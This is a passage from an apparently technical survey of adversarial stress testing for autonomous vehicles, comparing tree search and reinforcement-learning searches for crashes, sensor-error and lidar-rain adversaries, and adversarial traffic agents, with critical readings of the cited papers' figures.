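Koren and colleagues compared the solvers' efficiency by counting calls to `Step`, which took most of the computing time. Runs lasted up to 100 steps, and tree search used 2,000 iterations.

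| Scenario | Tree search: calls | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Deep reinforcement learning: calls | Deep reinforcement learning: reward | Calls, deep reinforcement learning as share of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | 43% |
| 3 | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 | 0.06% |

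Both solvers found collisions in every scenario, and deep reinforcement learning always found the path with the better reward. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search. Their table supports this for scenarios 1 and 3, but in scenario 2 it needed 43% as many.

Even the two small percentages depend on an unusual way of counting. For tree search, Koren and colleagues averaged the calls over 100 runs, then multiplied by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16 million in scenario 3. Deep reinforcement learning needed 16% as many calls as a single tree search in scenario 1, 43 times as many in scenario 2 and 6% as many in scenario 3.

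The two counts also stop at different points. The tree-search count ends when a rollout first hits the pedestrian, although the search continues looking for a more likely collision. The deep reinforcement learning count covers all of training, until the network has settled on a path. This difference favours tree search, while the multiplication by 100 and the access to positions and velocities favour deep reinforcement learning. For the two harder scenarios, a six- to sixteen-fold reduction is a fairer reading of the table than a reduction of several hundred times, but it is still a rough figure.

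The two methods also found different paths. In scenario 1, tree search had the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while deep reinforcement learning found a smoother curve that needed less acceleration. In scenario 3, a single seed set the disturbances of both pedestrians, so tree search could not improve one pedestrian's path without changing the other's. Its result included a burst of acceleration by a pedestrian whom the car never hit.

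Only scenario 2 gave the designers something to fix. The car hit a pedestrian who had simply kept walking, because the policy ignored her until she stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the area the policy monitors beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that in practice AST tends to find unavoidable crashes, and to find the same kinds repeatedly.

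### Is it really the most likely failure?

The $M$ in the crosswalk reward is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of the usual spread. When the six numbers vary independently, as they do here,

$$M^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{(a_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of the $i$-th number and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. If one number is two standard deviations from its average, another is one away and the rest are exactly average, $M$ is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

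Koren and colleagues use $-\log(1+M)$ as a substitute for the likelihood. The logarithm of a bell curve, however, is $-\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ plus a constant. Both decrease as $M$ grows, so they rank single disturbances in the same order, but they can rank whole paths differently because the search adds up the rewards over many steps. The table compares three ways of disturbing four steps, with penalties shown as positive numbers. The last column is for $-M$, which a follow-up study used a year later.

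| Disturbances over four steps | True cost, $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$ | Cost under $-\log(1+M)$ | Cost under $-M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M=2$ at all four steps | 8 | 4.39 | 8 |
| $M=4$ at one step, 0 at the others | 8 | 1.61 | 4 |
| $M=8$ at one step, 0 at the others | 32 | 2.20 | 8 |

A single jolt of 4 and four disturbances of 2 are equally likely under the bell curve, but the 2018 reward scores the jolt much higher. It even scores a jolt of 8 higher than the four disturbances, though that jolt is about 26 billion times less likely. The later reward is less biased, but it still gives a jolt of 8 the same score as four disturbances of 2. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability, but its crosswalk example still uses the Mahalanobis distance.

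The same choice explains part of tree search's poor scores. Koren and colleagues observed that tree search had trouble reducing the sensor errors to zero, and that small errors at every step added up. For a small $M$, $\log(1+M)$ is roughly $M$, which is much larger than the true penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}M^2$. At $M=0.1$, it is 19 times larger. Ordinary noise, drawn at random from the six bell curves, gets a penalty of about 1.2 per draw under this reward. A hundred such draws add up to about 120, not far from the 131 that tree search scored in scenario 1, so its path may have contained little more than ordinary noise plus the movement needed for the crash.

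Even with the exact log-likelihood, the most likely failure can look quite different from a typical one, because it is the failure that departs least from average conditions. The density of a bell curve is highest at zero, so the highest-scoring path has no sensor noise and a steady pedestrian wherever the crash allows it. Real runs have some noise at nearly every step.

The result for scenario 2 holds despite these objections. With a total of −1.7, the crash can involve one jolt of about 4.5 at most, or a few smaller ones, so it needs very little bad luck under any of the three measures. The scores in scenarios 1 and 3 do not show whether a more likely crash exists.

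The discount factor causes another distortion. Lee and colleagues give later rewards full weight, as the sum of logarithms requires. Koren and colleagues trained their network with a discount factor of 0.99, so a disturbance at step 100 counts only 37% as much as one at the start. The training therefore penalizes unlikely disturbances less if they come late.

Even with the right reward, the search may not find the best path. In their 2026 truck study, Warner and colleagues rewarded the log-probability itself, but the collisions AST found had a much lower average log-probability (−2,870) than those sampled with a generative model (−1,491).

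### One search for many starting positions

Both solvers in the 2018 experiment search from one fixed starting position. A tester also wants to know what happens if the car starts 40 metres away instead of 35, or the pedestrian walks more slowly. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) varied five starting values: the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position, and the speed of each. Dividing each range into two parts gives 32 combinations, and three parts give 243. Two or three parts are too coarse for a safety test, but with finer divisions, running a separate search for every combination quickly takes too much computation.

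Their solution was a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives only its own previous disturbance and the five starting values. From these it can build up a summary of everything it has done so far. This summary replaces the simulator's hidden state, as a list of past disturbances would, so the network no longer needs positions and velocities from the simulator. The network also needs to be trained only once to cover the whole range of starting values, because each run during training begins from a different random combination.

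Koren and Kochenderfer compared the general network with three methods that needed a new search for each start. They ran those methods from the centre of each of the 32 groups of starts. They tested the general network from the same 32 points, and also from several starts sampled within each group, keeping the best result. The rewards use $-M$, so they can't be compared with those of the 2018 experiment.

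| Method | Groups in which it found a collision (of 32) | Average reward of its collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per start | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| Ordinary network, one per start | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| General recurrent network, same 32 starts | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| General recurrent network, best start in each group | 32 | −134 | −92 |

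The general network found collisions that were much more likely than those the other networks found, even from starting points for which it had not been specially trained. The most likely one did not start at any of the 32 centre points, so a search limited to those points would have missed it. The general network settled on a solution after about 100 rounds of training, while the set of separate recurrent networks was still improving after 500.

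This method's full score of 32 isn't directly comparable with the other methods' scores, because it had several attempts per group and they had one. From the same starting points, it found 25 collisions, five fewer than the separate recurrent networks. A tester who needs to know whether a particular situation can end in a crash might still prefer to run a separate search for that situation.

Tree search had a better average reward than either of the networks trained for a single start, which is a weaker result for deep reinforcement learning than the 2018 paper suggested. But the averages cover different sets of collisions. Tree search found no collision in 11 groups, and if those groups need the most unusual disturbances to produce a crash, leaving them out improved its average.

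Like the list of seeds, the recurrent network works only if the adversary controls all of the randomness. Later work keeps the same objective but uses more detailed simulators. For example, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) looks for the most probable path to a set of failure states, which can include near misses as well as collisions.

### Searching for what a new version gets wrong

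Developers testing a new software version often want to find failures that the old version did not have. Lee and colleagues adapted the search to do this and called it *differential adaptive stress testing*. It runs two simulators, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds, so the systems face identical disturbances as long as they behave alike. The reward is high when the new system fails and the old one stays far from failure, and it includes the log-likelihoods of both paths.

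They used it to compare a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS, the older collision avoidance system. Starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten best paths from each, they found 28 paths, from 10 encounters, on which only ACAS X allowed a near collision. With the roles reversed, they found 39 paths, from 22 encounters, on which only TCAS failed. These counts are consistent with ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54%, but they are not accident rates.

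The individual cases showed the designers a drawback of the new system. ACAS X warns pilots later than TCAS does, which spares them many unnecessary alerts. But when one aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, the later warning sometimes left too little time to avoid the other.

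## How are errors in what the vehicle senses used as test inputs?

A sensor error changes the driving policy's input but not the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off. The car plans a route that would be safe from its reported position, but crashes into a wall because it is somewhere else. Other disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a slippery road, change the environment. In the crosswalk test, the adversary controlled both kinds, so the search could combine a small sensor error with a small change in how the pedestrian walked.

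### Who knows what

Write $s_t$ for the true state at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the error that the adversary chooses. The letter $a$ already stands for the disturbance, so let $u_t$ be the driving command. One step is then

$$o_t = s_t + a_t, \qquad u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, u_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ picks a command based on the observation $o_t$, which contains the error. The simulator $T$ then moves the car and the pedestrian from their true positions. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a policy with corrupted observations behaves exactly like a worse policy with correct ones.

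As in the crosswalk test, the driving policy and the adversary can both face a partially observable problem (a POMDP). The policy never receives the true state, and a black-box adversary cannot see the policy's memory, even if the simulator gives the adversary every true position and speed.

The adversary also needs a limit, since with unlimited errors it could hide every pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues allow only errors that keep the observation inside a set $B(s)$ of states close to the true one, for example all positions within half a metre, and treat all of these errors as equally acceptable. Their approach finds the worst outcome that bounded errors can cause. AST usually has no such boundary and instead penalises each error according to how unlikely it is, so it looks for the most likely errors that cause a failure.

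### The worst errors for a fixed policy

Suppose the policy has no memory, so its command depends only on the current observation. From the adversary's side, the policy and the simulator then merge into a single environment:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid s+a)\, T(s' \mid s, u)$$

The right-hand side adds up, over all possible commands, the chance that the error $a$ leads to that command and that the command leads to $s'$. It contains only the current state and the current error, which is the condition for an MDP. If the adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed, solving this MDP gives the worst possible errors. Zhang and colleagues show that the best adversary needs neither memory nor randomness here. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that the policy can still expect from state $s$ against that adversary. It satisfies

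$$V(s) = \min_{s+a \,\in\, B(s)} \sum_u \pi(u \mid s+a) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,u)\,\bigl[R(s,u,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, the values converge to the true ones. This works only for small problems with known transition probabilities. With a driving simulator, reinforcement learning has to approximate the answer from sample runs. AST replaces the reward, but it relies on the same merging of policy and simulator.

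Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, 2021) trained a neural network, the adversary, to choose errors in what simulated robots sensed. The adversary needed access to the robots' behaviour and the true state, but not to the robots' control networks. A four-legged robot called Ant earned an average reward of 5,687 without errors and 5,261 with random errors. With errors of the same maximum size chosen by the adversary, it earned −872 because it moved in the wrong direction.

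Tests with random noise can miss a serious weakness. For example, in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to simulated lidar-like readings and ran driving policies on 500 recorded Waymo scenarios at each noise level. This test shows how average performance declines as the sensor gets noisier, which helps compare policies, but it does not search for the particular sequence of errors that would cause a crash.

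### What memory changes

The 2021 paper proves that when the adversary is fixed, finding the best policy means solving a POMDP. A fixed adversary is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state, which is what a POMDP adds to an MDP. The best policies for POMDPs usually depend on past observations, because a sequence can reveal an error that no single observation could.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of false position readings in a small grid with one target and several traps. Their agent had learned a perfect route, but it repeatedly ran into a trap when an adversary could report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells. A POMDP solver found a policy with eight internal memory states that almost eliminated the effect of the same adversary.

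The 2020 paper argued that a POMDP cannot describe this kind of attack, because a POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed, while an adversary responds to the policy. The 2021 proof is compatible with this argument because it assumes a fixed adversary. When the adversary responds to the policy, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

Memory gives a network little protection without training against an adversary. The strongest attack reduced the Ant robot's reward to −872 with an ordinary network and to −513 with one that had memory. When the networks had trained against an adversary, the reward was 33 with the ordinary network and 716 with the one that had memory. On another robot, HalfCheetah, adding memory without this training made the result slightly worse.

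When a policy has memory, the tester can't simply merge it with the simulator, because the state must also include the memory, which is hidden and can affect the outcome decisively. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) used a tracker that deletes a vehicle after one second without a detection. A few more misses remove the vehicle from the planner's input if the detector has already missed it for 0.9 seconds, but change little if the detector has only just missed it. The true positions and speeds can be identical in both cases, so the adversary has to use the record of its own past errors to tell them apart.

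### Why an effective error has to last

In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues used a simpler tracker, called an alpha-beta tracker. It predicts the pedestrian's position, then moves that estimate 85% of the way towards the new measurement (a gain of 0.85). A second gain of 0.005 corrects the velocity estimate, but the example below ignores it because its effect is small.

If $e_t$ is the error left in the estimate and $a_t$ the error in the new measurement, then

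$$e_t = 0.15\, e_{t-1} + 0.85\, a_t$$

If one measurement places the pedestrian 1 metre from her true position, the estimate is off by 0.85 metres. If the next measurement is correct, the error falls to 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13 metres. Another correct measurement reduces it to about 0.02 metres.

| Step | Estimate error after a single 1 m error | After a 1 m error at every step | After errors alternating between +1 m and −1 m |
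|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| 2 | 0.13 m | 0.98 m | −0.72 m |
| 3 | 0.02 m | 1.00 m | 0.74 m |
| 4 | 0.00 m | 1.00 m | −0.74 m |

This tracker lets most of an error through, so its main protection is that it recovers quickly. A lower gain would make the initial error in the estimate smaller but longer-lasting. With a gain of 0.3, the estimate is off by 0.30, then 0.21, then 0.15 metres. Over all steps, the errors add up to 1 metre with either gain. The lower gain would also make the tracker slower to register a pedestrian who really has changed direction.

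A brief error usually does little harm because the car has time to correct it. If the simulation runs at ten steps per second and the car should be braking at 5 metres per second squared, a wrong position that stops it braking for one step leaves it 0.5 metres per second too fast. An error that lasts ten steps leaves it 5 metres per second too fast, and it may no longer be able to stop in time. An alternating error makes the car brake in some steps and not in others, which is less dangerous than not braking at all. A search for crashes will therefore tend to find errors that stay in the same direction, unless it can time a brief error for a moment when the car has no margin left.

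### Positions, lidar points or camera images

The adversary can add errors at different points in the driving system. It can shift the positions that the planner receives, or it can act earlier by changing the lidar points or camera pixels, which causes errors in the perception software's output.

| Where the error enters | What the adversary has to choose | Cost of a run | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
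| Object positions | A few numbers per step: two in the commercial truck test, four in the crosswalk test | Low, since no sensor simulation is necessary | The real perception software may never make the error |
| Lidar points | The fate of thousands of points per sweep, or just a random seed if a weather model draws them | Higher, since the detector must run on every sweep | Depends on the weather model, but the resulting position errors are the detector's own |
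| Camera images | Tens of thousands of pixel values or more per frame | High, since the simulator must also produce images | Covers the whole system, but arbitrary pixel changes may resemble no real fault |

Even a small camera image is a very large search space. *ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023) tested a policy that received images of 168 by 168 pixels in three colours, or 84,672 numbers per frame. The method chose when to add noise rather than searching over pixels. It learned a model of the policy's behaviour from recordings of normal driving and used it to identify moments when the policy seemed uncertain. Noise at those moments, together with changes to other road users' actions, increased collisions with vehicles by 35% and with pedestrians by 48%. This approach greatly reduces the search, but it can miss a failure that begins when the policy appears confident.

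### The lidar rain study

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied AST to lidar in simulated rain. Rain removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false ones where the laser reflects off drops. At each step, tree search selected a random seed rather than changes to individual points. A physical model of rain then used the seed to sample these effects and compute their likelihood.

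The tests used 123 clear-weather scenes, each 20 seconds long, from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The system under test was a chain of a detector, a tracker, and a prediction network that forecasts where other vehicles will go. Tracking counted as failed if a vehicle's estimated position was more than 2 metres off or the tracker lost the vehicle. Prediction counted as failed if the network's five most confident forecasts all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually went.

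The main comparison was with random search, which used the same rain model and number of iterations. The second baseline, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), uses the detector's internals to find the points most important for detection and removes them, regardless of how likely that is.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points changed in the whole scan |
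|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% |
| AST, heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour) | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% |
| AST, lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour) | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% |

ISO found failures in 85 scenes and AST in at most 63. Delecki and colleagues attribute the difference to ISO removing points from individual vehicles much more aggressively. They consider such removal unlikely in the real world. They describe AST's disturbances as smaller, which is correct for the affected vehicle. Across the full scan, however, AST changed about 37 times as many points as ISO, because rain falls everywhere in the scene.

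Random search is a fairer comparison for AST than ISO is, because it samples from the same simulated rain. In heavy rain, AST found failures in twice as many scenes as random search did, but its advantage was smaller in lighter rain. Some of the difference may come from extra computing time, since AST took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60. ISO took 200 minutes.

All the failures in the table were tracking failures. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures in lighter rain, AST found them in 29.3% of scenes, random search in 21.9% and ISO in none. ISO's removals stopped the tracker from following the vehicle at all, so there was no track to base a prediction on.

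In a simpler experiment, each lidar point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, so the most likely failure was the one with the fewest missing points. AST removed only 15 points in a single sweep, which changed the detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading by almost 180 degrees. The prediction network then forecast that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. ISO removed 112 points over the sequence.

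A brief error was enough here because a single wrong forecast counted as a failure. The test used recorded scenes and no planner, so it cannot show whether a car would have braked, swerved or ignored the forecast. In another scene, a neighbouring car was pulling away from a traffic light, and rain made it appear to turn into the tested vehicle's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that this could cause unnecessary hard braking, which is plausible and could be checked in a closed-loop test.

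### Small perception errors that cause crashes

Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, one based on numerical optimisation and the other on the Intelligent Driver Model. The adversary could move, rotate or remove each vehicle in the detector's output.

AST looks for the most likely errors that cause a failure, while this search looked for those with the best perception score. The score uses the standard measures for judging detectors, plus a penalty for one long gap in the detection of a vehicle.

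1. It removed one vehicle from the detections for the whole run and checked whether the car crashed.
2. If so, it shortened the gap as far as possible while the crash still occurred.
3. It then replaced random parts of the gap with slightly misplaced detections, and kept a change if the score improved and the car still crashed.

| Scenario | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Average position error after step 3 |
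|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |
| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres caused a collision. The errors clustered around the moments when the two vehicles were close. In some runs, the search shifted a vehicle's detected position a little further in successive detections, which gradually moved the tracker's estimate away from the true position. Most of these error sequences had better detection scores than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded drives. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a planner can drive safely with that detector.

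The paper's text gives the share of missed detections in the right turn as 0.074%, but by its own table the share is 0.74%.

The probability of such errors is harder to estimate. Sadeghi and colleagues built a statistical model of the real detector's errors and adjusted the driving system until 100 random draws from that model caused no collision in any scenario. By the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule, 100 clean runs still allow a crash rate of up to 3%. The errors that the search found had likelihoods under the same model in the top 5% compared with recorded data. But when the researchers changed these errors slightly at random, most of the crashes soon disappeared. The failures are therefore isolated points, and a high density at one point is weak evidence about the total probability of failing. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show whether this probability is above or below a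 given safety limit.

The simulation was only partly closed-loop, because the simulator computed the other vehicles' paths once and did not let them react to the tested vehicle. The researchers noticed very little difference from full simulation in these five scenarios, where the vehicles hardly interact, but the difference could be larger in dense traffic.

### Errors in camera images

Policies that go directly from images to steering and braking have no list of object positions to change, so *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the camera images of two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop CARLA runs while the other sensors worked normally. It simulated blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and small pixel changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there. It corrupted every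 frame, every 4th or every 11th, at 20 frames per second.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Corruption | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
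| Strong interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference in every 4th frame | 100 | 13 |
| Strong interference in every 11th frame | 100 × 0.216 = 21.6 | 100 |

More frequent blur did more damage to both systems. Even blur in every 11th frame, about twice a second, multiplied Transfuser's score by 0.36, which corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles. The results for interference show no clear trend. Interfuser scored better with strong interference in every 11th frame than with none, because in the undisturbed run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important. All the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, so chance may explain much of the variation.

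A car can score low without crashing. Transfuser scored 0.3 under constant interference with no recorded infraction, because the car got stuck after about 3 metres. A tester who counted only collisions would record that run as a success.

The researchers fixed the type and timing of the corruption in advance and didn't use the result of one run to choose the next, so these tests don't search for failures the way AST does. The tests show that the systems are fragile, but they don't identify the most likely failure or the smallest disturbance that causes one.

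Policies that adjust themselves during a drive complicate such tests further. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports one run with noisy images in which a car without adaptation sideswiped a vehicle that was cutting in, while the same car with adaptation completed the route without a collision. Because such a policy changes during the test, the state of the adversary's decision problem must include everything the policy has learned so far on that drive.

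### Where the error model comes from

The simplest source of an error model is the tester's judgement. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated the crosswalk test with two sets of assumptions, in which the position errors had standard deviations of 0.2 metres and 1 metre. A 1-metre error is five standard deviations from the average in the first set, which makes it about 160,000 times less likely, relative to no error, than in the second. The first set therefore strongly favours crashes caused by the pedestrian's movements, while the second also lets the search cause crashes through sensor errors.

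The sensing errors can also come from a specification. In their test of the commercial truck planner, Warner and colleagues set the standard deviation of the position error along the road to 1 metre plus 2 centimetres for every metre of distance, which gives 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. The standard deviation of the sideways error starts at 0.2 metres. They chose this model because real sensor noise is complex, skewed, specific to the hardware and expensive to measure. They treat it as an upper limit and argue that a truck whose sensors stay within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

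That argument holds for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. Ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre partly cancel, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. An error half as large that stays the same for all ten steps averages 0.5 metres, so it misleads the planner more even though it is within the limit at every step.

Testers can also fit a model of sensing errors to recorded data. Sadeghi and colleagues ran a detector on nuScenes recordings, compared its output with human-checked object positions, and trained a small network to predict which vehicles the detector would miss and by how much it would misplace the rest. This captures missed detections, which a bell curve of position errors cannot represent. But the model is based on one detector on one set of roads, and it is least reliable in rare situations, for which there is little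 data. Physical models such as the rain simulation can cover conditions missing from the recordings, but testers then have to trust the physics. More recently, researchers have trained diffusion models, a type of generative network, to produce whole sequences of sensor noise that lead to failures.

### Errors that persist in real sensors

Many real faults last for more than one step. Dirt on a lens hides the same part of every image, and a badly calibrated lidar shifts every object in the same direction. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends testing with delayed measurements and sensors that partly drop out, as well as with noise. If the car in the crosswalk test approaches at 11.2 metres per second with measurements that are 0.3 seconds old, at every step the pedestrian appears about 3.4 metres further away than she is.

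The table shows how much assuming independent errors distorts the likelihood of such faults. It compares independent position errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, both over ten steps and with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Each value is how far the log-likelihood of a sequence falls below that of a run with no errors. Each additional 10 points makes a sequence about 22,000 times less likely.

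| Errors over ten steps | Penalty if errors are independent | Penalty if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m at the first step, then none | 12.5 | 128 |
| 1 m at every step | 125 | 15 |
| Alternating between +1 m and −1 m | 125 | 4,400 |

The independent model assigns a far lower probability to the lasting error than to the brief one, and the correlated model does the opposite. The independent model also gives the lasting and the alternating error the same penalty, although few sensors would jump back and forth by 2 metres at every step. Since a tracker filters out brief errors and a crash usually needs lasting ones, the independent model heavily penalises the sensor faults most likely to cause a crash. A search that uses it will be biased towards crashes caused by unusual pedestrian behaviour, and a failure rate calculated from it can be much too low.

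AST can handle errors that are correlated over time, because the likelihood of a disturbance may depend on the current state. The tester can make the previous error part of the state and penalise only the change from it, and the adversary still chooses the same few numbers at each step. To set the correlation, however, the tester needs continuous recordings in which the true positions of the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians are known, and enough of them to include the rare faults that last for seconds.

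## How are other road users made adversarial, and when is the crash the vehicle's fault?

An adversary can also change how the surrounding traffic behaves instead of altering the sensor data. The driving policy then has accurate information about a dangerous situation. Unlike a sensor error, another road user can be at fault for the crash. If a simulated car swerves into the tested vehicle from the next lane, the collision may not reveal a defect in the driving policy.

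### A lead car trained to cause a crash

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, used reinforcement learning to train a car that makes the car behind run into it. Both cars drove on a straight simulated highway. Every 40 milliseconds, the adversary received the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed between the cars, and the time headway $t_h$, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. It then chose its own acceleration. Its reward at each step was

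$$R = \min\left(\frac{1}{t_h},\, 100\right)$$

The follower tried to keep a headway of 2 seconds, at which the adversary's reward was 0.5. The reward rose to 10 at a headway of 0.1 seconds. It had no likelihood term, so only fixed limits kept the lead car's behaviour plausible. The lead car could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and its speed had to stay within a set range.

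The followers were two neural networks from earlier work, one trained by imitating example driving and the other by reinforcement learning. For each network and speed range, Kuutti and colleagues did five training runs of 2,500 episodes, with each episode lasting up to five minutes.

| Lead car's speed range (metres per second) | Collisions per training run, imitation network | Collisions per training run, reinforcement learning network |
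|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |

Over all runs, the imitation network had 11,227 collisions and the other network had 16. Earlier tests with scripted lead cars had made the imitation network look safer. In those tests, neither network crashed in 10 hours of simulated driving, and the shortest headway was 1.74 seconds for the imitation network and 1.11 seconds for the other.

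The imitation network accelerated whenever the headway was above 2 seconds, even if the lead car was already slowing down. The adversary learned to exploit this flaw by opening a gap, waiting until the follower was accelerating hard to close it, and then braking as hard as it could.

However, 10 hours of scripted driving is too short for a fair comparison. Against the imitation network, the adversary needed an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes to cause its first collision, depending on the speed range. That is about 20 to 86 hours of simulated driving, so 10 hours of adversarial testing would probably have found no collisions either.

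### Changing recorded traffic and the lidar data with it

The policy tested against the highway adversary received exact speeds and distances. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) instead tested whole driving systems, from lidar data to planned path, by changing recorded scenes of city traffic.

1. It picks a nearby vehicle and changes that vehicle's acceleration and steering within set bounds. A simple model of how a car turns converts these changes into a path, so the vehicle cannot slide sideways or spin on the spot.
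2. It replaces this path with the closest one from a prepared set of feasible paths. None of these hits another road user or crosses the tested vehicle's original, human-driven path in a way that would cause a collision.
3. It removes the vehicle's points from the lidar recording, fills in the background, adds simulated points at the new position, and deletes points that the vehicle now hides.
4. It runs the driving system on the new data and scores the planned path. An optimisation algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next change.

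The third step lets the search exploit blind spots. In one scene, the altered vehicle was a bus, and the tested vehicle's plan led to a collision with a pedestrian crossing nearby.

The search maximises a sum of three costs:

$$L = \ell_{\text{IL}} + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}_{s}$$

The first cost term measures how far the planned path departs from the human driver's, the second measures collisions, and the third covers lane violations and harsh manoeuvres. For most tests, Wang and colleagues kept only two of the terms, which produced more collisions than all three did (for one system, in 32.0% of scenes compared with 29.5%).

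| Driving system | Collisions in original scenes | Collisions in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| Neural Motion Planner (NMP) | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT, a modular system | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3, an end-to-end system | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The average rises from 13.9% to 32.8%, an increase of 136%, although the paper's text gives the increase as over 200%. The search needed only 75 trials per scene with its most efficient algorithm.

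Each system received one second of lidar data and produced a five-second plan, which the simulator carried out without letting the system revise it. A real car replans many times in five seconds, so these figures don't measure how often the systems would crash in actual driving. The lack of replanning also helps explain why there were so many collisions even in the original scenes, which a human had driven through safely. A closed-loop test would be needed to show which failures would remain if the systems could replan.

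The altered scenes were partly specific to the system the search targeted. Those built against NMP caused collisions in 42.2% of NMP's plans but only 14.0% of P3's. Wang and colleagues also retrained P3 with such scenes, after which its collision rate fell to 17.7% in altered scenes and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original ones.

### An opponent with adjustable intensity

Neither of these searches lets the tester set how aggressive the other driver should be. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, added a setting for this, an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. They describe the surrounding vehicle's task as a POMDP. The adversary receives the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, but nothing about the tested policy's internal state. It can only slow down, keep its speed or speed up. Its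 reward at each step is

$$r = \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{adv}} + \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{eff}} + \omega_p\, r_{\text{penalty}} + \omega_c\, r_{\text{collision}}$$

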